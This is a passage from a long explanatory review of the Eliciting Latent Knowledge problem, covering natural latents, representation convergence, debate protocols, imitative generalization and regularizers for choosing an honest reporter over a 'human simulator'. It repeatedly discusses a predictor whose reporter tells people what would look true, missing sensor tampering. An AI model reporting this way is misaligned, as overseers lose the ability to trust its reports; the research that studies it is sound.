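So Bob's variable nearly determines Alice's, and the translation is a single comparison that checks whether the bias is at least one half. Translating from Bob to Alice requires only that Alice's variable satisfy redundancy and Bob's satisfy mediation. Alice's majority therefore doesn't have to be a full natural latent, and it isn't one, because the batches remain correlated once it is known (900 heads in one batch makes 900 in the other more likely than 600). ELK needs translation in this direction, with the human as Alice and the predictor as Bob.

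The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that it takes little computation. Bob may use the whole first batch as the hidden variable, and the translator then has to count 1,000 flips. Bob may also store the bias encrypted with a fixed key, and the theorem would still apply. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason, which the theorem doesn't depend on, to expect a more convenient representation. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that can pass only limited information between parts of its computation will often represent it.

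Its conditions are also hard to meet in the SmartVault. If the footage is a flawless loop, nobody can work out the diamond's location from it, so redundancy between the diamond and the footage fails. The state of the room at two different moments might be a better pair of observables. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever one component of a system persists while the rest gets scrambled, and a diamond stays put while the air around it mixes. But the human's and the predictor's predictions about the room would have to agree, and the predictor may understand thefts that the human can't imagine. Natural latents also don't always exist, even approximately.

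### Organizing knowledge around questions

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a third notebook tagged for both subjects, because the clerk would otherwise fetch them twice for a visitor who asks about both.

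The notebooks correspond to hidden variables, and a set of them is a perfect condensation if the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proves that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same questions approximately correspond to each other. Two minds that organize their knowledge well enough would therefore have concepts that translate into each other's. A follow-up post, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), adds that a small part of the stored information is then enough to answer typical questions. If a predictor were organized like this, a direct translator would have to look at only a few variables to find the diamond.

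However, the theory doesn't count computation, so the clerks can follow any instructions without penalty, no matter how laborious. An encrypted notebook is no longer than a readable one, so encrypting a notebook and putting the key in the notebook that clerks always fetch would barely change the score. Demski also notes that a near-perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. Finally, training rewards predictors for accurate forecasts rather than for condensation, and a network can forecast accurately without keeping its knowledge in separate notebooks.

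### Similarity between trained networks

Whether real networks converge on the same concepts is partly an empirical question. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks become more alike internally as they become more capable, even when one handles images and another text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, including in comparisons with the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

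The result depends on the measure of similarity. One method feeds the same inputs to two networks, lists each input's nearest neighbors among the activations of each network, and counts how many neighbors the lists share. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks' similarities between all pairs of inputs. Two networks might both place one photograph of a vault closest to another photograph of a vault, yet differ in how far they place both from a photograph of a bicycle.

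Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked these measures against chance by randomly shuffling the input pairings. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models and comparisons across many layers had inflated the raw scores. After the correction, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared, while agreement about neighbors still grew. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove the trend when applied to the highest score over all layers. They consider it an open question whether networks converge globally.

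Models can also be similar for reasons other than a shared picture of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random parameters. So training made the models less alike, and much of the similarity came from their common architecture. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the processing of inputs and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. CKA is one of the disputed measures, but the comparison shows that a high score alone is weak evidence of common concepts. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts from related topics clustered robustly in three of four models, but true synonyms with different wording did so in only one.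 This is better explained by models learning which words occur together than by models sharing deep concepts.

These studies mostly concern models of text and still images. ARC's predictor forecasts what will happen after a given sequence of actions, a setting that *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes as largely unexplored.

Even strong convergence between networks would only partly answer the question about c. If capable systems all approach the best model of reality, two predictors far better than people might resemble each other more than either resembles a human. The evidence makes it plausible that translation takes little computation for today's models and familiar subjects, where simple probes often succeed. It is much weaker evidence about a predictor that has discovered ways of tampering nobody has thought of.

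### Reasons to expect a costly translation

ARC's Bayes nets may make translation look easier than it would be with a real predictor, which Christiano and colleagues expect to be messy. Such a predictor might combine rough correlations with deduction, use different models for different situations, and keep learning while it runs. They think this would make honest reporting harder, if anything. One reason is that a translator would need a separate mapping for each way the predictor represents a diamond, and would have to recognize which one was in use. The simulator needs only the predicted video and the actions, whose form the designers have chosen.

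Using a tidy Bayes net would also be difficult, because exact inference in Bayes nets is NP-hard. In ARC's example, the predictor computes the joint distribution over all its variables. With only 100 yes-or-no variables, that distribution has 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, so in general a real predictor has to approximate and may compute only what it needs to predict the video.

Suppose the model is unsure whether a thief has picked up the diamond yet, and stores just two numbers, a 50% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal and a 50% chance that it is in the thief's bag. A translator that treated these as independent would give a 75% chance that the diamond is in at least one of the two places, but the right answer is 100%. To do better, the translator has to recover the connection between the two possibilities from elsewhere in the network or work it out again. The direct translator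 may therefore not have a finished picture of the world to read from. The human simulator also has to do inference, but it can copy the shortcuts that people use, which need little enough computation for a human brain to do them.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how networks work internally, also has hardness results. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each neuron combines the outputs of the layer before it. A circuit is a subset of the neurons, and it is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete for one known input. When one circuit must be sufficient for every possible input, the problem belongs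 to a class that theorists believe is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every input on which it might fail.

The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient algorithms for finding circuits close to the smallest possible size, under five notions of approximation. It is hard, too, to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set whose activations, copied from a run on another input, make the network produce that input's output.

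Some weaker questions can be answered quickly. A "quasi-minimal" circuit is a sufficient circuit containing one neuron that is known to be essential. An algorithm can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. The rest of the circuit may still contain many useless neurons.

We can also easily find neurons that are active on every example in one set and inactive on every example in another, by running all the examples and looking. Of these problems, this is the closest to reading out a concept, and it shows that search isn't the only obstacle to ELK. Given examples of crude tampering and of normal operation, a quick scan might find a neuron that responds to tampering, but it might just as easily find one that responds to pictures a human would find suspicious, and we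 couldn't tell from the examples which one it had found.

### What worst-case hardness implies

Like the earlier result about decision trees, these theorems concern the hardest cases, so they don't show that any particular trained network is one of them. Training neural networks is also NP-hard in the worst case, even for some networks with only three neurons, but gradient descent routinely trains networks with billions of parameters. Finding a small circuit for a single input can also be rewritten as a satisfiability problem, a standard kind of logic problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice.

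These theorems also aren't about translation itself. Finding out where the diamond is doesn't require finding the smallest circuit that produces the predicted video, and a reporter has to work for only one predictor. A good translator could exist, and training could find it, even if every question about minimal circuits in that predictor were intractable.

The results rule out a general guarantee, so a fast method must fail on some networks, solve an easier problem, or exploit structure that real networks happen to have. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have such structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often find circuits that match the network on the tested inputs but fail on others, as expected if the methods solve only the easier problems.

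*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of how much structure can help. It studies whether a system could ignore one of its input variables without ever changing its decisions. If the system is given as a compact circuit, this problem is coNP-complete, about as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. Simas then examines a classifier of handwritten digits that reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce every decision on 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are necessary over all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs.

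Simas could establish this without trying billions of inputs because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a simple range of inputs, so comparing pairs of leaves that give different answers is enough. A large neural network has no such list of leaves. Simas notes that finding a useful structure and confirming that it exists takes additional work.

The hardness theorems are of limited use in ARC's game because they prove only that difficult networks exist, while a counterexample needs a plausible story in which training produces one. A person could deliberately write an obfuscated program to defeat any reader, but there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce one. Messiness and unfinished inference seem more worrying, because a predictor could easily acquire both just by getting better at prediction.

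### Training the predictor to think in human terms

If translation takes heavy computation because the predictor thinks in concepts foreign to humans, one could try to train it to use more familiar ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested adding a term to the predictor's loss that rewards human-compatible concepts. In a deliberately cartoonish version, the predictor scores better if people who study its "digital brain" have an easier time and find more interesting things. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one whose neurons match nothing familiar.

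ARC replied that insisting on familiar concepts may not be competitive. The best predictor could be an incomprehensible model that only unrestricted gradient descent finds. In that case, a developer who insisted on familiar concepts would get a worse predictor and could lose out to one who didn't. ARC granted that the idea might work in practice if the loss of performance were small and developers agreed to accept it, but it wanted a method that doesn't rely on such an agreement.

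Karnofsky asked why the same objection doesn't defeat every proposal, since they all push training away from a simulator that needs little computation and towards a translator that needs more. The answer was that the reporter should take much less compute to train than the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 units and the reporter 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, while doubling the predictor's raises it to 210. The argument depends on the assumption that the reporter is small, which is itself in doubt when translation is difficult.

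Christiano's separate objection to the reward was that a network rewarded for looking interesting could grow neurons that look interesting but do nothing. The reward would have to depend on how the network makes its predictions, and nobody had a definition that achieved this. Christiano thought the proposal might work if interpretability researchers became good enough, but they would then deserve most of the credit. Showing that the proposal is competitive in general would require showing that every alien model has a comprehensible counterpart with the same behavior and similar complexity. This is a much stronger claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis, which covers most human concepts but not the rest of what a predictor might use.

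LawZero, a research organization led by Yoshua Bengio, has a more detailed design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose variables are sentences, each either true or false. Before training, a separate process labels most of the data as communication, so the dataset contains "the guard wrote that the diamond is on the pedestal" rather than "the diamond is on the pedestal". Only direct measurements, proofs, computed results and hypotheses appear as plain factual sentences.

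Whenever someone asserts a claim, the system must include the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the assertion. A component called the Explainer generates further sentences that might explain the data, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities and never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have in the world.

In this design, asking how likely an observer is to say the diamond is there should produce the human simulator's answer, and asking how likely it is that the diamond is there should produce the direct translator's. The correspondence c would be almost trivial, because the predictor's hidden variables would already be in human language.

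The approach then works only if the factual sentence really refers to the diamond. Developers can't train for this directly in the cases that matter because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, a training objective can't depend directly on variables that are hidden from them. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favor the truth because it is the more compact explanation. If the diamond is on the pedestal, that one fact explains the guard's note, the owner's remark and the reading on a scale, which would otherwise need separate explanations. They also assume that the distinction between facts and claims will carry over to new subjects because language is built from reusable parts. They call these assumptions premises to be tested, not proven results, and they specify what the labeling process must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

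The first assumption looks weakest in the hard case. If a single trick causes false reports from the guard, the owner and the scale, "this is what a careful observer would conclude" explains all three reports as compactly as a true account of the theft does. The true account would be worth including only if it improved the predictor's other forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully resolve ELK, because the network could hold beliefs that never surface as sentences. Their safety argument is meant to work anyway. It groups possible predictors by their training loss and bounds the chance of ending up with a dangerous one:

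P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. To take invented numbers, if one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm.

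A human simulator gives reason to doubt both expectations. It needs no goal and no plan to deceive. It treats "is true" as "would look true to a person", and this single error makes it wrong about every well-hidden theft, so its false reassurances are consistent with one another without any further coincidence. If that reading is also easier to compute, training could favor it for reasons unrelated to harm, and C could be large, in which case the bound would still be valid but no longer reassuring.

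ARC's objection about competitiveness also applies in part. The predictor can answer directly from its neural network or average over explanations that the Explainer proposes. The explanations take extra computation. If the direct answers depend on patterns that nobody can put into sentences, requiring them to be expressed in language may make the predictor less accurate, while leaving them unexpressed brings back the original translation problem.

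## Improving the human's answers: assistance, debate and imitative generalization

Developers could also collect better labels without changing the predictor. The baseline fails because a simulated observer would give the same answer as the labeller in every training example. If some examples contained a trick that fools the observer, and somebody who knew what had happened labelled them, the human simulator would have a higher loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues consider getting such labels from the person who devised the trick, people with AI assistants, and people who have adopted the best available model of the world.

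### Labels from whoever planned the trick

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching the video, and then labels what really happened. The camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and plans to exploit number 9. An observer who studies the video and the actions thinks of vulnerabilities 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer contradicts the operator's label and is penalized in training.

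The operator doesn't have to be smarter than the observer, because making a plan is often easier than working it out afterwards. For example, a person can quickly write and encrypt a sentence that an equally clever person might never recover.

However, the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore simulate a more careful observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. Doing this perfectly would take too much computation, but the reporter only has to do about as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage despite the exploit, it has presumably detected the exploit, and Christiano and colleagues argue that a good enough simulation of human reasoning would detect it too. If the predictor misses the exploit, the direct translator also gets the label wrong, so no training example favors the direct translator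 in either case.

The careful observer still fails when a plan relies on something that no human knows. For example, a series of harmless-looking actions might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting an unknown fact about transistors. A human operator could only have found those actions by luck, and would be surprised by their effect. A reporter that has learned to give the operator's answers will therefore still report that the camera is working.

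### Assistants that extend what people know

AI systems might help people learn the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. With enough help, an operator could deliberately plan the transistor attack and label it correctly. A simulation of an unaided human would then mislabel it.

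The assistants have to be honest themselves. Several proposals try to ensure this by training them only on tasks that can be split repeatedly until a person can judge the pieces directly. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it up and passing the parts to copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer in one step, and repeat the process with that model. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner.

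Christiano and colleagues assume that one of these proposals works as well as anyone could hope, and still find a counterexample based on the amount of computation required. Gradient descent changes a network in whatever way improves its forecasts, while people, with or without assistants, learn through changes they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. For instance, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a future version that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts.

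As an example with invented numbers, suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, a competitive method can add at most 10, and teaching people everything the predictor knows would take 1,000. The labels then reflect the best understanding people can reach with 10 units. A reporter that simulates a person with that understanding fits every label but misses any tampering that can be recognized only with the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

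This counterexample is only a possibility. It would fail if people with assistants could learn whatever gradient descent learns about as efficiently, but nobody has shown that they can. The gap between what the two can learn may well be small in subjects where good forecasts depend on a few clear principles, and large where they depend on millions of weak correlations.

### How a debate can check a long computation

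Justifying the assumption that the assistants are honest is a separate research problem. The mathematical theory of this problem for debate began in 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard problems by watching two powerful debaters.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a program will print "yes" after 1,048,576 steps, and Bob disagrees. The judge can check one step but not a million. Alice has to state what the program's memory contains at the halfway point. If her claim is false, either the first half does not produce the memory she stated, or the second half does not lead from it to "yes", or both. Bob chooses a half to dispute, Alice states the contents of memory in the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

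Bob wins if he can tell at each round which half contains an error, which he can do here by running the program himself. The 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computation, who can always make a check like this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a problem that can arise when debaters have limited computation, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. It also appeared in practice when people held debates.

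Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 1,000 difficult subclaims, one of which is false. Alice and Bob may both have good independent evidence that the claim is false without being able to find the false subclaim. Bob then has to pick a subclaim at random, with a one in a thousand chance of finding the error. The judge can't accept Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any correct argument of that length.

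One remedy is to require the whole argument to be written out in steps that a person can judge. *Doubly-efficient debate*, an earlier protocol, does this and lets an honest debater win with limited computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that humans can judge may be far too long for an AI to write down, even if the version that another AI can judge is short. A translation in the hard case would probably have this problem.

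### Putting the burden on the prover

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division into subclaims but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides the claim. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

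In the example with 1,000 subclaims, Bob could give each one a probability of 99.9%. If the subclaims are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, its probability is only about 37%, and Alice has to show that one of Bob's numbers is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated.

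The same defense also blocks some correct arguments. If all 1,000 subclaims are true, each of Bob's estimates is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Errors that small are very hard to demonstrate, but together they undermine the conclusion. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore holds only if the prover can solve the subproblems and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. If every efficient argument for a claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. The first version of their paper had an error in the main theorem, which they traced to the definition of stability and corrected in July 2026.

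The theorem also holds only on average over a range of questions, so it allows mistakes on a few of them. Another limit is that Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, since the proof constructs his strategy by having a fixed Alice play against herself many times.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove both limits for the same class of problems. In their protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim for the next round. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie by checking one of them at random. If Alice says that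 only 50 do, a single lie could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He therefore objects that the argument is too sensitive.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob assigns each subclaim i a probability p_i of being drawn. He needs every set B of errors that could overturn the conclusion to satisfy

sum of p_i over i in B ≥ 1/ρ

and ρ is the smallest number for which some choice of the p_i achieves this. It is about 4 with 66 papers and exactly 50 with 50. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate somewhat more than ρ^d times makes success nearly certain. With five levels, ρ^d is about 1,000 for ρ = 4, while the full tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, subclaims at the bottom.

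Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's judgments but no knowledge of how they reach them. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries. A method that handles more sensitive arguments would therefore have to use some structure in human judgment.

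### Searching for the model that predicts best

Even a perfect debate does not remove the work of doing science. Imitative generalization tries to avoid that work by using gradient descent to search for knowledge that people could adopt. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes discussed it as an addition to debate.

Let z be a proposed change to a person's model of the world. The search looks for the z with the highest value of

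log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(o_i | x_i, z)

P_H(z) is how plausible the person finds the change z before looking at the data. The second term covers the training cases. In each case, x_i is what came before, o_i is what happened next, and P_H(o_i | x_i, z) is the probability that a person who had adopted z would assign to o_i. Asking people about every candidate z would take far too long, so a trained model predicts their answers. The person who finally uses z would also need AI assistants, because z may be too large to read.

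If this worked, people would get the best model the computing budget could find, including physics they would never have discovered themselves. An operator could use the model to plan the transistor attack and label the result, which a reporter limited to ordinary human science would label incorrectly.

The counterexample is ontology mismatch. We would like the search to add transistors to the human model and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were, but the best model may have no such variables. The plausibility term favors familiar models, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose people find a model with diamonds in it 2^10,000 times more plausible than an alien one, which gives it a 10,000-bit advantage. If the alien model saves 0.05 bits per video frame, it gains 50,000 bits over a million frames and ends up with the higher total score.

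A person who adopts the alien model can predict the video but can't say whether the diamond is in the room. It would be worse if the search kept the name "diamond" but changed its meaning, for instance to "whatever makes the camera show a diamond". People might not notice, and their labels would then train a human simulator.

Such a mismatch can also arise without deeper physics. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society using principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They are most worried about models that people would not recognize as a set of abstractions. They think a tidy difference, such as atoms in place of solid objects, is unlikely and relatively easy to handle, because ordinary science might discover it with fewer resources than gradient descent does.

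They think the mismatch might be overcome, because understanding a model may take much less work than discovering it. Suppose aliens ran our universe as a simulation and gave us their code, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the simulation's rules unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the code running, we might find the parts that correspond to people and chairs in a few years, and the match might be obvious once we had it. But to turn this into a training method, researchers have to describe how people would recognize the right match in any model. Without such a description, they are again choosing between a direct translator and a simulator that fit the same data.

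### Checking a translation by debate

Debate might seem to help here, since it lets a person check work that is too long to read. In the Game of Life example, suppose that Alice says an object of type E is present and gives its pattern of a million cells. No person could compare them all. If one cell doesn't match, however, Bob can find it by running the comparison and point it out, and the judge only has to look at that cell. (This argument is as sensitive as an argument can be, since one wrong cell overturns it, so Li's protocol would reject it. It works in an ordinary debate because Bob can find the error easily.)

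The judge has checked that the cells match the pattern, but not whether the pattern is what people mean by an E. The correspondence c has to determine that. Alice might argue that the pattern moves in a straight line and changes the block counts the way an E should. But a soup built to imitate an E would do the same, and a dishonest debater could argue that anything with the right block counts is an E. To decide between these arguments, the judge needs a standard for correct translations.

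The theorems about debate represent human judgment as an oracle that correctly answers each small question at the bottom of the debate. Here, nobody knows which small questions would settle whether a translation is right. Debate could therefore let a person confirm that a reporter has carried out a long translation correctly. But it could show that the translation is the right one only if people could first break down what makes a translation right into pieces small enough to judge.

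### A theorem about better evaluators

All these methods improve the evaluator and then train the reporter to agree with it. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues examined this kind of training using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for its utility, the reward it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides.

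In the main example, an AI sees three weather measurements and answers a question. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers can't observe it, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward. If a wind gauge jams and always shows zero, the distribution changes because one variable now follows different probabilities. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it behaves optimally under each of them.

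The definition of honesty uses the agent's own model, A. For a question about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible value ŷ. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess, and it can be wrong. A football referee who mistakenly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call for that reason, is honest but not truthful.

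The positive result shows that honesty and truthfulness are the same when the agent's observations determine the true value of Y and the agent is capable enough. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that approaches optimal behavior under every change of distribution must have a nearly correct causal model. When the observations determine Y, the agent's best guesses are therefore always right beyond some level of capability, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones and rewarding true answers would reward honesty.

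In the SmartVault, the footage and the plan may not determine where the diamond is, for example if the thief sometimes drops it. An agent rewarded for true answers still does best by giving its best guess, so this isn't a serious problem. When the developers can't observe something, however, they can only reward answers that agree with an evaluator's, which is a more serious problem.

The impossibility theorem covers that case. It has four conditions:

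- The training reward is for matching the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
- It does make mistakes on some other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The conclusion is that training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof generalizes the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Both agents are optimal on the training distributions, so by the fourth condition training might return either one, and they part ways wherever the evaluator is wrong. (If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a companion theorem shows that every robustly capable agent is a simulator.)

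The theorem depends heavily on its fourth condition, which comes close to assuming that nothing in the training process favors honesty. The theorem is still useful, because it shows what a method would have to change. An operator's labels, AI assistants and imitative generalization all make the evaluator right more often, but they satisfy the theorem's conditions as long as the evaluator is still wrong somewhere. Training may then produce a simulator of the improved evaluator, as in each of the counterexamples above. Debate would violate the third condition if it made the evaluator right about every question in every situation, but its guarantees cover only questions with suitable arguments.

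The hard case also violates two of the framework's background assumptions, and both failures make matters worse. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true one, including the variable in the question. If the predictor has no variable for the diamond, P_A(Y = y) is undefined until somebody supplies c, and so is honesty. They also assume that agents make optimal use of their models. This fails because the counterexamples to an operator's labels and to AI assistance both depend on the amount of computation that reasoning and learning require.

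The fourth condition is therefore the natural one to target. Developers could add a penalty that depends on how the reporter computes its answers, so that training favors one of two reporters that give the same answers on the data.

### A predictor that trains new models as it runs

So far we have assumed that the predictor uses one fixed set of concepts, so one translator could work for every input. A more capable predictor might train a new model for each input. Given an unfamiliar lock, for example, it might first learn a small, fast simulation of that lock and then use it to forecast the video. This inner model may contain information found nowhere else in the predictor, and its concepts may differ from one input to the next. The reporter then can't rely on a translation learned in training and has to learn a new one while answering the question.

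The reporter could do this by training an inner reporter for the inner model, but that inner reporter could also be a human simulator. Researchers would have designed the outer training with great care to prevent this. The loss gives the reporter no obvious incentive to take the same precautions, since it would be just as low if the reporter used plain gradient descent on human-sounding answers.

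One of three tentative responses that Christiano and colleagues offer uses imitative generalization. The system learns to point out the inner model to people, who then apply a solution to ELK directly to that model. Developers train the outer reporter on the resulting answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that learning to find the inner model is easier than learning both to find it and to train a reporter for it.

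Another option is to ask the model for a certificate for its inner reporter. A solution to ELK would select a reporter for some property, such as being the fastest one that answers a broad range of questions well, and that property would be evidence that the reporter's answers are good. The certificate would be similar evidence about the inner reporter. How to combine the evidence from the two levels is an open question.

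The third response is to do nothing and hope that the solution carries over, because whatever rewards an honest outer reporter also rewards using an honest inner one. Christiano and colleagues don't find this especially plausible for any of the methods they have examined. It seems even less plausible if the predictor uses its inner model to plan, for instance to decide which calculations to do on a scratchpad. A powerful planner that aims for a low training loss may recognize inputs that could never have appeared in training, and its answers to them could be anything.

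The extra computation may be manageable, because a predictor of this kind already solves a learning problem for every input and a competitive method would add only a little computation to each. But people can't be consulted during this inner training, so the reporter would have to learn enough about human judgment to answer in their place.

Some complicated predictors don't raise this problem. For example, a predictor that makes logical deductions can probably be treated much like one that does inference in a Bayes net, because its symbols keep the same meaning. Christiano and colleagues set inner learning aside mainly because they saw no way to make progress on it before solving the simpler case. They couldn't say whether the simpler case makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

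### If computation were unlimited

The objection to AI assistance depends on a limited budget. Without one, the problem might disappear, because people and their assistants could keep doing science until they understood everything the predictor knew.

When readers put this to Christiano in an online discussion, he guessed that the strategy would still fail without a lot of further work, although the counterexamples would become stranger and less obvious. Relying on a vastly scaled-up version of human deliberation would probably require solving the whole alignment problem. He thought anyone willing to give up some capability could simply train the model to predict what people would predict instead of what will happen. Debate and science could improve those predictions, but the system could never foresee more than people with such help can. Christiano knew of no solution without that limit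 that was "merely very computationally expensive", and he thought finding one would probably be most of the way to solving the problem.

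## Choosing the honest reporter by its cost

A penalty on a reporter's length, its running time, or its use of certain parts of the predictor might make training more likely to produce the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues tried several such penalties and found a counterexample to each.

In their setup, training repeatedly draws an example from the data. A person asks a question about it that should have a clear answer, and the reporter answers from the predictor's latent state. The person then scores the answer, giving zero to a good one and a positive number to a bad one. Training looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

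L + λR

Here L is the average score (the question-answering loss), R is the penalty, or regularizer, and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. ARC's pseudocode uses 0.1. With D for the direct translator and S for the human simulator, training prefers the translator if

L_D + λR_D < L_S + λR_S

If the labels contain no errors and both reporters answer every training question well, the losses L_D and L_S are equal, so the translator has the lower total whenever R_D < R_S, however small λ is. If the simulator gets some hard questions wrong, the translator can still have the lower total with a higher penalty, as long as the difference in penalties is less than (L_S − L_D)/λ. With λ at 0.1, for instance, a loss that is lower by 0.2 outweighs a penalty that is higher by less than 2.

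All of this assumes that training finds the reporter with the lowest total, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

### Description length

The simulator has to contain a whole human model, a method of inference, and a way to extract the video from the latent state. The translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. It doesn't need to model how robbers behave or how diamonds move, because the predictor has already computed what happens. So we might expect the translator to be shorter.

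ARC's pseudocode squares each of the reporter's parameters and uses the sum as the penalty. This is a crude stand-in for description length, but the counterexample applies to other measures too.

Narrower questions seem to increase the translator's advantage. A reporter that answers only "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" needs very few definitions if it translates, but still needs most of the human model if it simulates. Even one honest narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could train a general reporter that has to agree with it.

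The counterexample is a very large predictor, whose translator can become larger than the simulator, as in the Game of Life. As the predictor grows, defining "diamond" alone eventually takes more bits than the entire human model, so asking only about diamonds no longer helps.

One possible reply is that the definitions make another part of the description unnecessary. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), Christiano notes that the predictor's model and the correspondence c together largely determine the human's model, so a description that includes c might need to add very little to specify the human's model. But he suspected that this would still take a longer description than specifying the human's model directly. People may arrive at their model by looking for a simple one that predicts well, in which case a direct description of it is short. There is no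 particular reason why picking a correspondence at random would tend to produce such a model. Christiano called the argument shaky and wanted to check it on specific examples.

### Running time

The simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up the answer. The second penalty is therefore the time the reporter takes to answer, averaged over the training questions. It works only if the reporter's parameters affect how long it runs. Developers would calculate the time from the network's design and the input instead of using a clock, so that gradient descent could reduce it.

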